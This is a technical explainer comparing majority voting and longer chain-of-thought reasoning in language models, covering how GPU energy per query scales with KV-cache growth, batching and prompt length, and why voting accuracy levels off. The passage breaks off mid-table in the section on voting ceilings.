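# Diminishing Returns from Test-Time Compute: Majority Voting and Longer Reasoning Compared on Energy and Accuracy

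## What are majority voting and longer reasoning, and what does it mean for their returns to diminish?

Test-time compute is the computation a trained language model does while answering a question, beyond what one short direct answer would need. Developers use it to raise accuracy without building a larger model. One common method is majority voting, in which the model answers the same question several times and a program returns the most frequent answer. Another is longer reasoning, in which the model generates intermediate working before it answers. Both use electricity, and the accuracy gained from each additional unit of electricity eventually shrinks.

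### How a model generates an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary typically contains between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens To Agents*. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe generation as a loop. The network takes in the text so far and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the result. The loop ends when the software picks a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. Every generated token requires another pass through the network, so energy estimates usually start from token counts.

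How the software picks the token matters a great deal for voting. It could always take the most probable one, which is greedy decoding. More often it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and that is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The network first gives each candidate token a raw score *u*, and the software divides the scores by the temperature τ before it turns them into probabilities:

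p(token *i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ / τ)

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the effect of temperature with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. At a temperature of 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, where sampling is nearly greedy. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

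Two runs on the same question can differ because each draw depends on the text before it, so one different draw can affect all the later ones. If one run starts its working with "Each large pizza" and another with "In total", they may take different routes and reach different answers.

Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, 2025) traces this to how servers group requests. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how many requests the server processes together. The rounding can decide between two nearly tied tokens. In one test, a large open model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 distinct texts.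 All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

### Majority voting

A short arithmetic problem from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook can illustrate both methods. Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small pizzas with 8 slices each. How many slices does he eat if he finishes everything? The answer is 48.

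Suppose a model samples five answers, each with its own working. The samples below are invented.

| Sample | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 16 = 32 and 2 × 8 = 16, then 32 + 16 | 48 |
| 2 | 16 + 8, counting only one pizza of each size | 24 |
| 3 | 16 + 8 = 24 for one of each size, then 24 × 2 | 48 |
| 4 | 2 × 16 = 32, then 32 + 8, forgetting the second small pizza | 40 |
| 5 | 2 × 16 = 32 and 2 × 8 = 16, then 32 + 16 | 48 |

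The vote counts only the final answers in the last column, so 48 wins with three votes out of five. If sample 5 had also been wrong and answered 32, then 48 would still have won with two votes, because no other answer would have had more than one. The rule is strictly a plurality vote, although nearly everyone calls it majority voting.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under the name self-consistency. Given *m* samples with final answers a₁ to aₘ, it returns the answer *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis is that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. Samples 1 and 3 above took different routes to 48, and samples 2 and 4 made different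 errors. The method can fail when a question has one tempting wrong answer, because most of the samples may give that answer and the vote then returns it.

Voting helps only if the samples differ, so Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, instead of decoding greedily. The answers must also be comparable, so they restrict the method to problems whose answer comes from a fixed set, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. The same number can still be written in different ways. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025) point out in *Iterative Deepening Sampling for Large Language Models* that 1/√3 and √3/3 are equal, and a naive count would split their votes. A program that checks algebraic equivalence fixes this, but it may need on the order of *N*² comparisons for *N* varied answers. Code is harder to compare because two correct programs rarely match character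 by character, so a vote over code needs another test of agreement, such as whether the programs give the same outputs.

Majority voting also needs a rule for ties and a rule for samples with no readable answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asks researchers to state both rules in advance, and excludes unreadable answers from the count.

### Longer reasoning

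The other method, longer reasoning, generates a single, longer answer. On the pizza problem, one chain might read, "16 + 8 = 24, but he bought two of each size, so that is too few. 2 × 16 = 32 and 2 × 8 = 16. 32 + 16 = 48." The chain contains the same mistake as sample 2 in the table, but later tokens can correct it because it stays in the text. The tokens in this intermediate text are called reasoning tokens, and there can be from a few dozen to tens of thousands of them.

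According to Barolo, writing out the steps helps because the network has a fixed number of layers and can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. A model that has to state the total at once must fit all the arithmetic into one or two passes. If it first generates "2 × 16 = 32", the 32 becomes part of its input, and the next passes can use it.

There are two ways to get a model to write out its reasoning, and studies that compare "reasoning" with something else do not always mean the same one. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues in the same style. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used eight handwritten examples for their arithmetic questions. This does not change the model, and the chains are usually a few sentences long. A reasoning model has had extra training to produce long chains without such a prompt.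 Its developers give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of text that ended in correct answers more probable. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained this way. Some smaller models instead learn by imitating the reasoning of a stronger one. A reasoning model typically puts its working between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its final answer.

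"Longer reasoning" can mean switching from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, or having the same reasoning model produce a longer chain of thought. Switching models changes the network's parameters as well as the amount of text, so only the second comparison isolates the effect of the extra tokens.

Hariri and colleagues call lengthening a chain single-trajectory scaling. They call voting leaf-level scaling because it compares only finished answers, which are the leaves of the tree of possible texts. The samples in a vote cannot influence one another, whereas each token in a chain depends on all the earlier ones. This dependence allows corrections, but it also means that an early misconception can affect everything after it. The methods are easy to combine, since a system can vote over several long chains. A third family of methods scores unfinished answers and drops the weak ones.

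### Token budgets

A token budget is the number of tokens that a model may, or must, generate on a question. To enforce a ceiling, the software stops generation when the count reaches it. But a chain that stops in the middle of its working usually contains no answer and is marked wrong, so researchers often force an answer at the ceiling. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this by adding the marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the words "Final Answer:", and letting the model complete the line. For programming questions, it opens a code block instead. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tests reasoning limits that double from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000, and allows a few more tokens for the forced answer, such as 16 for a multiple-choice science question and 1,024 for a program. Results from a hard cut-off and from a forced answer are not interchangeable,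 even when the budget is the same.

To make a model reason for longer, the software suppresses the closing marker when the model is about to generate it, inserts the word "Wait" and lets generation continue. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "budget forcing" for both shortening and extending reasoning. In the paper's example, a model asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry" was about to answer two, but after the inserted "Wait" it recounted and reached three. Chen and colleagues instead insert a whole sentence, "Wait! Maybe I made some mistakes! I need to rethink from scratch.", at growing intervals.

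The number of times "Wait" is inserted and the number of tokens can be controlled separately. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses one procedure for each. The first fixes how many times the software inserts "Wait" and lets the length vary up to the model's limit of 32,000 tokens. The second keeps inserting "Wait" until the chain reaches an exact length. Users of commercial models mostly can't set either number and instead get a "thinking effort" setting, which Barolo notes has replaced temperature altogether in some models, including GPT-5.

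A model may also use far fewer tokens than its limit allows. If a model with a limit of 32,000 tokens finishes after 2,000, its energy use depends on the 2,000 it generated.

### The benchmarks

In this field, accuracy means the share of questions that a system gets right on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers or automatic tests.

| Benchmark | Contents |
|---|---|
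| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems, a selection from the larger MATH dataset |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for top US high-school students, with 30 problems a year |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, at PhD level |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school to professional level |
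| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to write, which automatic tests then check |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, with new ones added over time |
| Common-sense tests | Mainly HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge) |

The smaller a benchmark is, the more one problem changes the score. One more correct answer raises a score on a single year's AIME by 3.3 percentage points, but a score on MATH-500 by only 0.2. The names of benchmark groups can also be imprecise. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (Jin, Wei and Brooks, 2025) compares majority voting and reasoning tokens on twelve benchmarks in three groups, and puts GPQA Diamond under mathematics. Its common-sense group includes MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, so that group tests much more than common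 sense.

### Energy, and two meanings of "return"

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy. A device that draws one watt uses one joule per second, or 3,600 joules in an hour, which is one watt-hour. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, uses one watt-hour if it draws 400 watts for nine seconds. Jin and colleagues read the power draw of their GPUs throughout a run and add it up over time. Energy per query is the energy used to answer one question, including all samples and reasoning tokens.

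G(B) is a system's accuracy when it uses B joules per query. The average return is G(B)/B, which papers often call accuracy per joule. The marginal return is the rise in accuracy between two levels of energy use, divided by the difference in energy. The numbers below are invented and describe one reasoning model at six energy budgets.

| Energy per query (J) | Accuracy (%) | Average return (points per J) | Marginal return (points per extra J) |
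|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | – |
| 200 | 40 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 400 | 60 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 800 | 70 | 0.088 | 0.025 |
| 1,600 | 72 | 0.045 | 0.0025 |
| 3,200 | 71 | 0.022 | −0.0006 |

Returns diminish when the last column falls. Here that begins at 400 joules, although accuracy keeps rising until 1,600. The average return peaks at 200 joules, where the model still gets most questions wrong. The average rises as long as each additional joule adds more accuracy than the average so far, and falls once it adds less. A short budget can therefore have the best accuracy per joule even when using more energy would make the model much more accurate. Whether the extra accuracy justifies the energy depends on the value of a right answer. In the last row the marginal return is negative because the extra computation made the answers slightly worse. Hariri and colleagues allow for this in their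 definition of a scaling curve, which need not rise with the budget.

Some studies report the marginal return per token or per sample, which approximates the return per joule only if each token or sample uses about the same energy. Charts can also mislead, because many have a horizontal axis on which each step doubles the compute or energy used. If accuracy rises by five points with every doubling of energy, such a chart shows a straight line, even though the sixth five-point gain takes 3,200 joules if the first takes 100.

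To compare methods, researchers often plot each system's accuracy against its energy and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats. One system beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Among the systems in the table, the first five are on the frontier. The sixth is not, because it uses 3,200 joules and is less accurate than the one that uses 1,600. A five-sample vote that used 500 joules and reached 55% would also be off the frontier, since 400 joules of reasoning already reach 60%. The frontier excludes wasteful choices but doesn't show which of the remaining systems to use. For example, the 1,600-joule system is on it, even though it uses twice the energy of the previous row for two more points of accuracy.

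## How much energy does an extra sample or an extra reasoning token use?

An extra sample uses about as much energy as the one before it, or less if the GPU has spare capacity. An extra reasoning token uses more than the one before it, because the GPU has to read more stored text to generate it. On a busy server, the difference can be large. By one estimate, a single chain of about 12,000 tokens uses four times as much energy as six separate samples of about 2,000 tokens each. On a GPU that handles one request at a time, late tokens use only slightly more energy than early ones.

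### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A model answers a question in two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

Prefill draws more power than decode, but decode lasts longer and uses more energy when answers are long. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, giving it four 2,048-token prompts at a time. When the model generated one token per prompt, so that nearly all the work was prefill, the GPU was active 98% of the time and drew about 559 watts. When it generated 128 tokens per prompt, the GPU was active 57% of the time and drew about 273 watts. With sixteen prompts at a time,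 the GPU used 1,028 joules to generate one token for each prompt and 11,455 joules to generate 512, so the tokens after the first accounted for 91% of the energy. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) likewise found that prefill added negligible energy when answers had 256 tokens, even with 2,048-token prompts.

Decode depends on the KV cache. For every token in the text, each layer of the network computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. In a step called attention, the network compares a new token with the keys of all earlier tokens to find the relevant ones, then combines their values. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software keeps them in the GPU's memory as the KV cache. Without it, the network would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

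The GPU still has to read the whole cache for each new token, and the cache grows by one entry each time. With a 105-token prompt, the GPU reads 105 entries to generate the first token of the answer and 2,152 to generate the 2,048th, for a total of 2.3 million. For a chain of 11,896 tokens, it reads 72 million entries, although the chain is less than six times as long. Six separate answers of 2,048 tokens need only 14 million, because each one starts again from the prompt.

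### How researchers measure the energy

Researchers usually measure the energy use of NVIDIA GPUs with NVML, the company's management library. NVML provides a running total of energy used, in millijoules, which researchers can read before and after a run. It also provides the current power draw, in milliwatts, which they can read repeatedly and multiply by time. Vellaisamy and colleagues used the energy total because NVML averages power over a full second on their GPUs, and a short answer may take less time than that.

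A GPU's built-in power readings can be quite far off. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared the readings of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with those of an external power meter. The error was about 5% of the power draw, whereas NVIDIA's documentation gave a constant 5 watts. On the A100 and H100, two data-centre GPUs, the built-in readings covered only a quarter of the running time, and for one short program they ranged from 80 to 200 watts. These gaps should matter less in a long run under a steady load, since the unmeasured moments resemble the measured ones.

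Even a perfect GPU reading leaves out the energy used by the host computer's processor and memory, by machines kept idle in case demand rises, and by cooling. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues counted all of these for Google's Gemini assistant in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips accounted for 58% of that, the host processors and memory for 25%, idle machines for 10% and data-centre overhead for 8%. The total was therefore 1.72 times what the chips alone used.

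Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which the journal *Joule* published in 2026, estimate the energy per query from the power of a whole server:

energy per query (Wh) = PUE × (server power in kW × output tokens ÷ tokens per second) ÷ 3.6

The tokens per second are the server's total output across all the requests it is handling. Dividing a query's tokens by this rate gives the query's share of the server's time. Multiplying that time by the power in kilowatts gives kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts them to watt-hours. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Oviedo and colleagues mostly assume values between 1.05 and 1.40. Their standard server has eight H100 GPUs and a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts, and they assume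 it typically runs at about 70% of that. The full formula also has a factor for future efficiency gains, which they set to 1 for present-day systems.

For example, if a server draws 7.14 kilowatts and generates 2,300 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes up 0.13 seconds of its time and uses 0.93 kilojoules. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, the total is 1.12 kilojoules, or 0.31 watt-hours. This equals the median Oviedo and colleagues found for ordinary queries, with a median length of 300 tokens, when they ran 10,000 random combinations of inputs for models with more than 200 billion parameters. For long reasoning queries, with a median length of 5,000 tokens, the median was 3.91 watt-hours.

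The long-query figure is probably too low. The benchmarks behind the server speeds went up to only 4,000 output tokens, and Oviedo and colleagues assumed the speed stayed constant beyond that point. In real systems, speed often declines as the cache grows.

GPU energy readings leave out the host computer and the cooling. This matters less when researchers compare two methods on the same machine. If the host and cooling add a similar proportion to both, the ratio between the methods stays about the same. The rest of this section covers GPU energy only.

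### A fixed cost and a cost per step

Vellaisamy and colleagues divide the energy of a batch, meaning a group of requests that the GPU handles together, into two parts:

E(*N*) = E_fixed + *N* × E_step

*N* is the number of tokens the model generates for each request. E_fixed is the energy used for prefill and setting up the run, which doesn't depend on answer length. E_step is the energy of one decode step, which adds one token to every answer in the batch. Dividing E(*N*) by the number of requests gives the energy per request, and dividing again by *N* gives the energy per token.

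Generating more tokens can lower the energy per token while raising the total. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B handled sixteen requests at a time on an H200, each with a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. When it generated 10 tokens per request, the GPU used 7.46 joules per generated token and 1.19 kilojoules for the whole batch. When it generated 512, the GPU used 0.72 joules per generated token and 5.93 kilojoules for the batch.

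The difference between the totals implies that each step used about 9.4 joules, or 0.59 joules per request, and that the fixed part was about 1.1 kilojoules. That fixed part was spread over 160 tokens in the short run and 8,192 in the long run, so the average energy per token fell tenfold even though each additional token still used about 0.59 joules. The 0.59 joules is therefore the relevant figure for estimating how much energy more reasoning uses.

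Under this model, extending an answer by 500 tokens uses less energy than generating a new 500-token answer, since a new answer may need its own prefill. The saving can be large if the prompt is long. Cache growth reduces the saving, but the model leaves this out by assuming that every step uses the same energy.

Vellaisamy and colleagues present the formula as an approximation for short ranges only. They fitted it to runs of 10, 128 and 512 tokens, and in the cases they list it was within half a percent for the longest runs but up to 39% off for the shortest. They also measured answers of up to 8,192 tokens, with sixteen requests at a time and prompts of 512 tokens. Past a certain length, the energy per token stopped falling and rose well above its starting level. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average rose from 0.337 joules per token at 128 tokens to 1.6 at 8,192, and for Llama-3.1-8B it rose from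 0.548 to 2.358.

The rise is probably less steep on a commercial server. Most of these runs used a basic implementation of attention, and a more efficient one, FlashAttention-2, cut the energy per token by 52% in one test with sixteen prompts of 2,048 tokens.

### The SIMPLE law

Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula that includes the growth of the cache. They began by counting the operations that the network performs. Let *P* be the number of tokens in the prompt and *d* the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. When the model generates its *t*-th token, the cache holds *P* + *t* − 1 entries, and comparing the new token with them and combining their values takes 4*d*(*P* + *t* − 1) arithmetic operations in each layer. Adding these up over an answer of *N* tokens gives

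4*d* × (*PN* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2)

The *N*² in this sum is the source of the rising cost. The rest of the network does the same amount of work for every token. Reading from memory follows the same pattern as the arithmetic, with one part that grows with the cache and one that doesn't. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues then removed the terms that made little difference, merged the others and arrived at this formula for the GPU energy of one request, in joules:

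E = θ₁*d*²*LP* + θ₂*dLR*(*PN* + *N*²/2) + (θ₀ + θ₃*dL*)*N*

*L* is the number of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which make comparisons in parallel, and *R* is the number of sets of keys and values divided by the number of heads. In older models every head has its own set, so *R* is 1. In many newer ones, groups of heads share a set, which lowers *R* and makes the cache smaller. The remaining symbols are the four coefficients, which Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted to measurements.

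| Coefficient | Value | What it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 3.308 × 10⁻¹¹ | Prefill, which grows in proportion to the prompt |
| θ₂ | 1.041 × 10⁻⁹ | Reading the cache, which grows with the square of the output length |
| θ₃ | 2.020 × 10⁻⁷ | The rest of the work per output token, which is larger for larger models |
| θ₀ | −1.866 × 10⁻³ | A small constant correction per output token |

The first term depends on the square of *d*, so long prompts use especially large amounts of energy in large models. Only the second term contains *R*, and the design of attention can affect energy use more than the number of parameters does. With prompts and answers of 512 tokens, the law gives about 14 millijoules per token for Llama 3.2 1B, where *R* is ¼, and 51 for OPT 1.3B, an older model of similar size where *R* is 1.

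If the formula is divided by *N*, it gives the average energy per token. The average falls at first, as more tokens share the cost of prefill, and then rises as the cache grows. It is lowest at

*N** = √(2θ₁*dP* / θ₂*R*)

This length is small for a short question. With a 105-token prompt, it is about 165 tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. Nearly every reasoning chain is longer.

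### Six short samples or one long chain

Majority voting and longer reasoning can be compared under this law using the same model and prompt length. For Qwen3-1.7B (*d* = 2,048, *L* = 28, *R* = ½) and a prompt of 105 tokens, the average for the 2024 AIME problems, the law predicts that prefill uses 0.4 joules. It also predicts that each output token uses 0.0097 joules for the work that doesn't depend on the cache, plus 0.00003 joules for every token already in the text.

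The part of a token's energy that grows with the length of the text exceeds the fixed part once the text reaches about 330 tokens. The first token of the answer uses about 0.013 joules, the 2,048th about 0.074, and the 11,896th about 0.37, or 28 times as much as the first.

| | One sample of 2,048 tokens | Six such samples | One chain of 11,896 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 2,048 | 12,288 | 11,896 |
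| Prefill (J) | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Reading the cache (J) | 69 | 414 | 2,148 |
| Other work per token (J) | 20 | 119 | 116 |
| Total (J) | 89.3 | 536 | 2,264.5 |

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues report the totals for the single sample and the chain, and the breakdown is calculated from their coefficients. The long chain uses 4.2 times as much energy as the six samples, although it has slightly fewer tokens. Nearly all of the difference comes from the cache. This comparison covers only energy, and the six short samples and the long chain also differ in accuracy.

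Voting loses part of this advantage when the samples are longer. Under the law, doubling the number of samples doubles the energy, while doubling the length of a chain that is already thousands of tokens long nearly quadruples it. The difference in energy between the methods therefore depends on the length of each sample and on the total number of tokens.

### How far to trust the estimate

The energy estimate for the 2,048-token sample is better supported than the one for the long chain. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted the law to 13 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts and outputs of 64 to 4,096 tokens. A chain of 11,896 tokens is almost three times as long as anything in their data. Qwen3-1.7B was also not among the 13 models. The law's estimates of energy per token were off by 12% on average for the fitted data, and by 13% for models that the researchers left out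 of the fit in turn. The error could be much larger for a chain this long.

All the measurements come from a single H100 running one type of serving software, so the coefficients may not apply to other hardware. The law also covers only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many of the largest models run on several GPUs and are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

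The law also has no term for the number of requests on the GPU. In the experiments, the server received 1,000 requests at once. Long outputs fill the GPU's memory, so fewer requests fit at the same time, which also raises the energy per token. The cache term probably includes some of this effect. If so, it overstates the energy used to read the cache itself but is still roughly right for a crowded server.

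The common alternative is a linear model, in which every output token uses the same amount of energy. If each token of the long chain used 0.0436 joules, the average in the 2,048-token sample, the chain would use 519 joules, slightly less than the six samples. Under the SIMPLE law, by contrast, one option uses four times as much energy as the other.

There is good evidence both for and against a quadratic term in output length. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues fitted a linear formula to each of their 13 models, and it was off by 38% on average. SweetSpot, an earlier formula by the same group that adds the square of the output length, was off by only 1.8% when fitted the same way. This strongly supports the quadratic term under heavy load and for outputs of up to 4,096 tokens.

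*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* found that energy use rose almost linearly with output length, with an R² of 0.999 (1 would be a perfect fit). Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, tested small models on a consumer graphics card, one request at a time. Qwen3.5 0.8B used 319 joules per prompt with reasoning off and 2,244 joules with it on, because reasoning made it generate about seven times as many tokens. The energy per token hardly changed, rising from 0.62 to 0.64 joules.

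Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how many requests share the GPU. At every decode step, the GPU must read both the model's parameters and the cache. Qwen3-1.7B's parameters take up about 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes each, and its cache takes up about 115 kilobytes per token, or 1.4 gigabytes at the end of a 12,000-token chain. If the GPU is working on this chain alone, it reads 3.4 gigabytes for an early token and 4.8 for a late one, about 40% more. If it is working on 50 such chains, they share one reading of the parameters, which comes to only 0.07 gigabytes per chain. Each chain still needs its own cache, so a late token requires about 18 times as much reading as the first.

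Measurements of a larger model on realistic serving software fall between the two. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen 3 32B on a B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU. They gave it ordinary conversations with reasoning off and hard science questions with reasoning on.

| | Conversation | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average output (tokens) | 627 | 7,035 |
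| Largest batch (requests) | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token with 128 requests (J) | 0.209 | 0.312 |
| Energy per token with the largest batch (J) | 0.151 | 0.312 |
| Energy per answer (J) | 95 | 2,192 |

With the same number of requests on the GPU, the long answers used 1.5 times as much energy per token. When each task used its largest batch, the ratio was 2.1, because the long answers took up more memory and fewer fitted in a batch. Answers that were 11 times as long thus used 23 times as much energy. Energy grew faster than the linear model predicts, but more slowly than in the Qwen3-1.7B example, where the energy per token more than quadruples between 2,048 and 11,896 tokens. Growth was slower partly because the larger model has a smaller cache relative to its size, with eight heads sharing each set of keys and values, compared with two in Qwen3-1.7B.

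The fourfold difference is therefore best read as an estimate for a small model on a fully loaded server. For larger models or lighter loads, the evidence suggests a smaller energy penalty for long reasoning chains.

### Batching and shared prompts

Batching lowers the energy per token in two ways. Each reading of the parameters serves every request in the batch. A GPU also draws some power even when idle, and a larger batch spreads this static power over more tokens. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five.

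The batch size needed to get most of the saving depends on the model and the software. In *Understanding Efficiency* (2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B with a basic research library, the decode savings levelled off at about four requests. On the serving software that Chung and colleagues used, the savings for a 30-billion-parameter coding model levelled off at around 512 requests. DeepSeek-R1 was still becoming more efficient at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

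Samples for a majority vote are easy to batch because they are independent of one another. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured Llama-3.2-1B on an H200 with prompts and answers of 512 tokens. A single request used about 2.2 joules per token, and sixteen requests at once used 11.2 times less per token. If those sixteen requests had been samples for a vote, the fifteen extra samples would have added only about 43% to the energy used by one sample alone.

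Extra samples add little energy only on a GPU that would otherwise be underused, such as one in a laboratory or a home computer. On a busy commercial server, other people's requests already fill the batch, so each extra sample uses its full share of the energy. Much published data comes from underused GPUs and can therefore overstate the energy that both methods use in practice. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that estimates based on such conditions overstate the energy use of commercial systems by a factor of 4 to 20. The error is probably larger for a long chain than for a vote that a laboratory runs as a batch, because a chain generates its tokens one after another and cannot fill a batch on its own.

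Longer texts reduce the benefit of batching. In the test of Llama-3.2-1B, the advantage of sixteen simultaneous requests over one fell from 11.2 to 3.7 times when prompts grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Memory also limits how many requests fit in a batch. Chung and colleagues could run only 64 simultaneous requests to GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on one H100. With two H100s they could run 2,048, and the lowest energy per token they could reach fell by 68%, even though the second GPU also drew power. Short samples use less memory than long chains, so a server can usually fit more of them in a batch. In the published version of their study, Oviedo and colleagues cite smaller batches as one reason long reasoning queries use so much more energy.

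Samples for a vote also share a prompt, so the server can process it once and reuse the cached result for all of them, a technique called prefix caching. This saves almost nothing for a short question. In the Qwen3-1.7B example, prefill uses 0.4 of the 89.3 joules per sample, so sharing it among six samples saves 2 of 536 joules.

Processing the prompt once for all samples saves substantial energy when the prompt is long and the answer is short. For a prompt of 5,000 tokens and an answer of 247, the SIMPLE law gives 138.1 joules for Llama 3.1 8B, including 88.8 for prefill. Five samples would use about 690 joules if the model processed the prompt separately for each, and about 335 if it processed the prompt once. This doesn't reduce the energy used for generation, because the model still has to read the prompt's part of the cache for every token of each sample.

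### Agents with long contexts

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, send much longer prompts than chat users do, because each request may contain the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its earlier steps. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues applied their law to the median request of GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which has 68,000 tokens of context and 247 tokens of output. Typically about 63,000 of the input tokens are already cached from earlier requests. They compared three cases for Llama 3.1 8B.

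| Energy per request (J) | 5,000-token prompt | 68,000-token prompt, nothing cached | 68,000-token prompt, 63,000 tokens cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 88.8 | 1,207.8 | 88.8 |
| Reading the cache | 43.2 | 573.8 | 573.8 |
| Other work per token | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Total | 138.1 | 1,787.7 | 668.7 |

Without prefix caching, the request with the longer prompt uses 13 times as much energy as the one with the short prompt. Caching cuts the prefill energy by 93%, but the request still uses 4.8 times as much, because the GPU reads all 68,000 entries for every output token. Each additional output token uses 2.35 joules with the long context and 0.20 with the short one, whether or not the prompt was cached. These figures are also extrapolations, and they go further beyond the fitted data than the reasoning example does, because the longest prompts in that data had 4,096 tokens.

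If the law holds at these lengths, long prompts also narrow the energy gap between voting and longer reasoning, because most of the cache then comes from the prompt and a few thousand tokens of reasoning add little to it. Once the 68,000-token prompt has been processed, one chain of 12,288 tokens would use only about 7% more energy than six samples of 2,048 tokens.

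## Why does majority voting level off, and when does it make answers worse?

Majority voting levels off because it can only find the answer that the model is already most likely to give. Extra samples raise the chance that the vote lands on that answer. Once the vote lands there nearly every time, more samples use energy but add almost no accuracy. If the most likely answer is wrong, extra samples lower accuracy, because a single sample would sometimes have been right.

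### Voting between two answers

The arithmetic is simplest when a question has two possible answers, such as yes and no. Let *q* be the probability that one sample is right, and assume that the samples are independent. A vote of three is right if all three samples are right, which has probability *q*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*). For *q* = 0.6 this comes to 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, gives the general formula for an odd number *n* of votes:

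P(vote is right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* above *n*/2

Here *k* is the number of right samples, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*.

| Votes | Accuracy if *q* = 0.6 | Accuracy if *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.267 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 |
| 101 | 0.979 | 0.021 |

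With enough votes, majority voting almost always gets a question right if the model answers it correctly 60% of the time, and almost always gets it wrong if the model answers it correctly 40% of the time.

The gains shrink because extra votes matter only when the count is close. Two more votes can overturn a result only if the leading answer is one vote ahead and both new votes go to the other answer. At *q* = 0.6, the leader is one vote ahead in 72% of three-sample votes, 42% of nine-sample votes and 19% of 25-sample votes. The first two extra samples therefore add 2.4 percentage points of accuracy each, while the 76 samples between 25 and 101 add less than 0.2 points each. If a coin toss settles ties, adding one vote to an odd number doesn't improve accuracy, so four votes are exactly as accurate as three.

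### The ceiling for a whole benchmark

On a real benchmark, *q* differs from question to question, and its average doesn't determine how much voting can help. Three invented yes-or-no benchmarks show this. A single sample scores 60% on each.

| How often the model is right | One sample | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 100% |
| Always on 60% of the questions, never on the rest | 60% | 60% |
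| Always on 40% of the questions, a third of the time on the rest | 60% | 40% |

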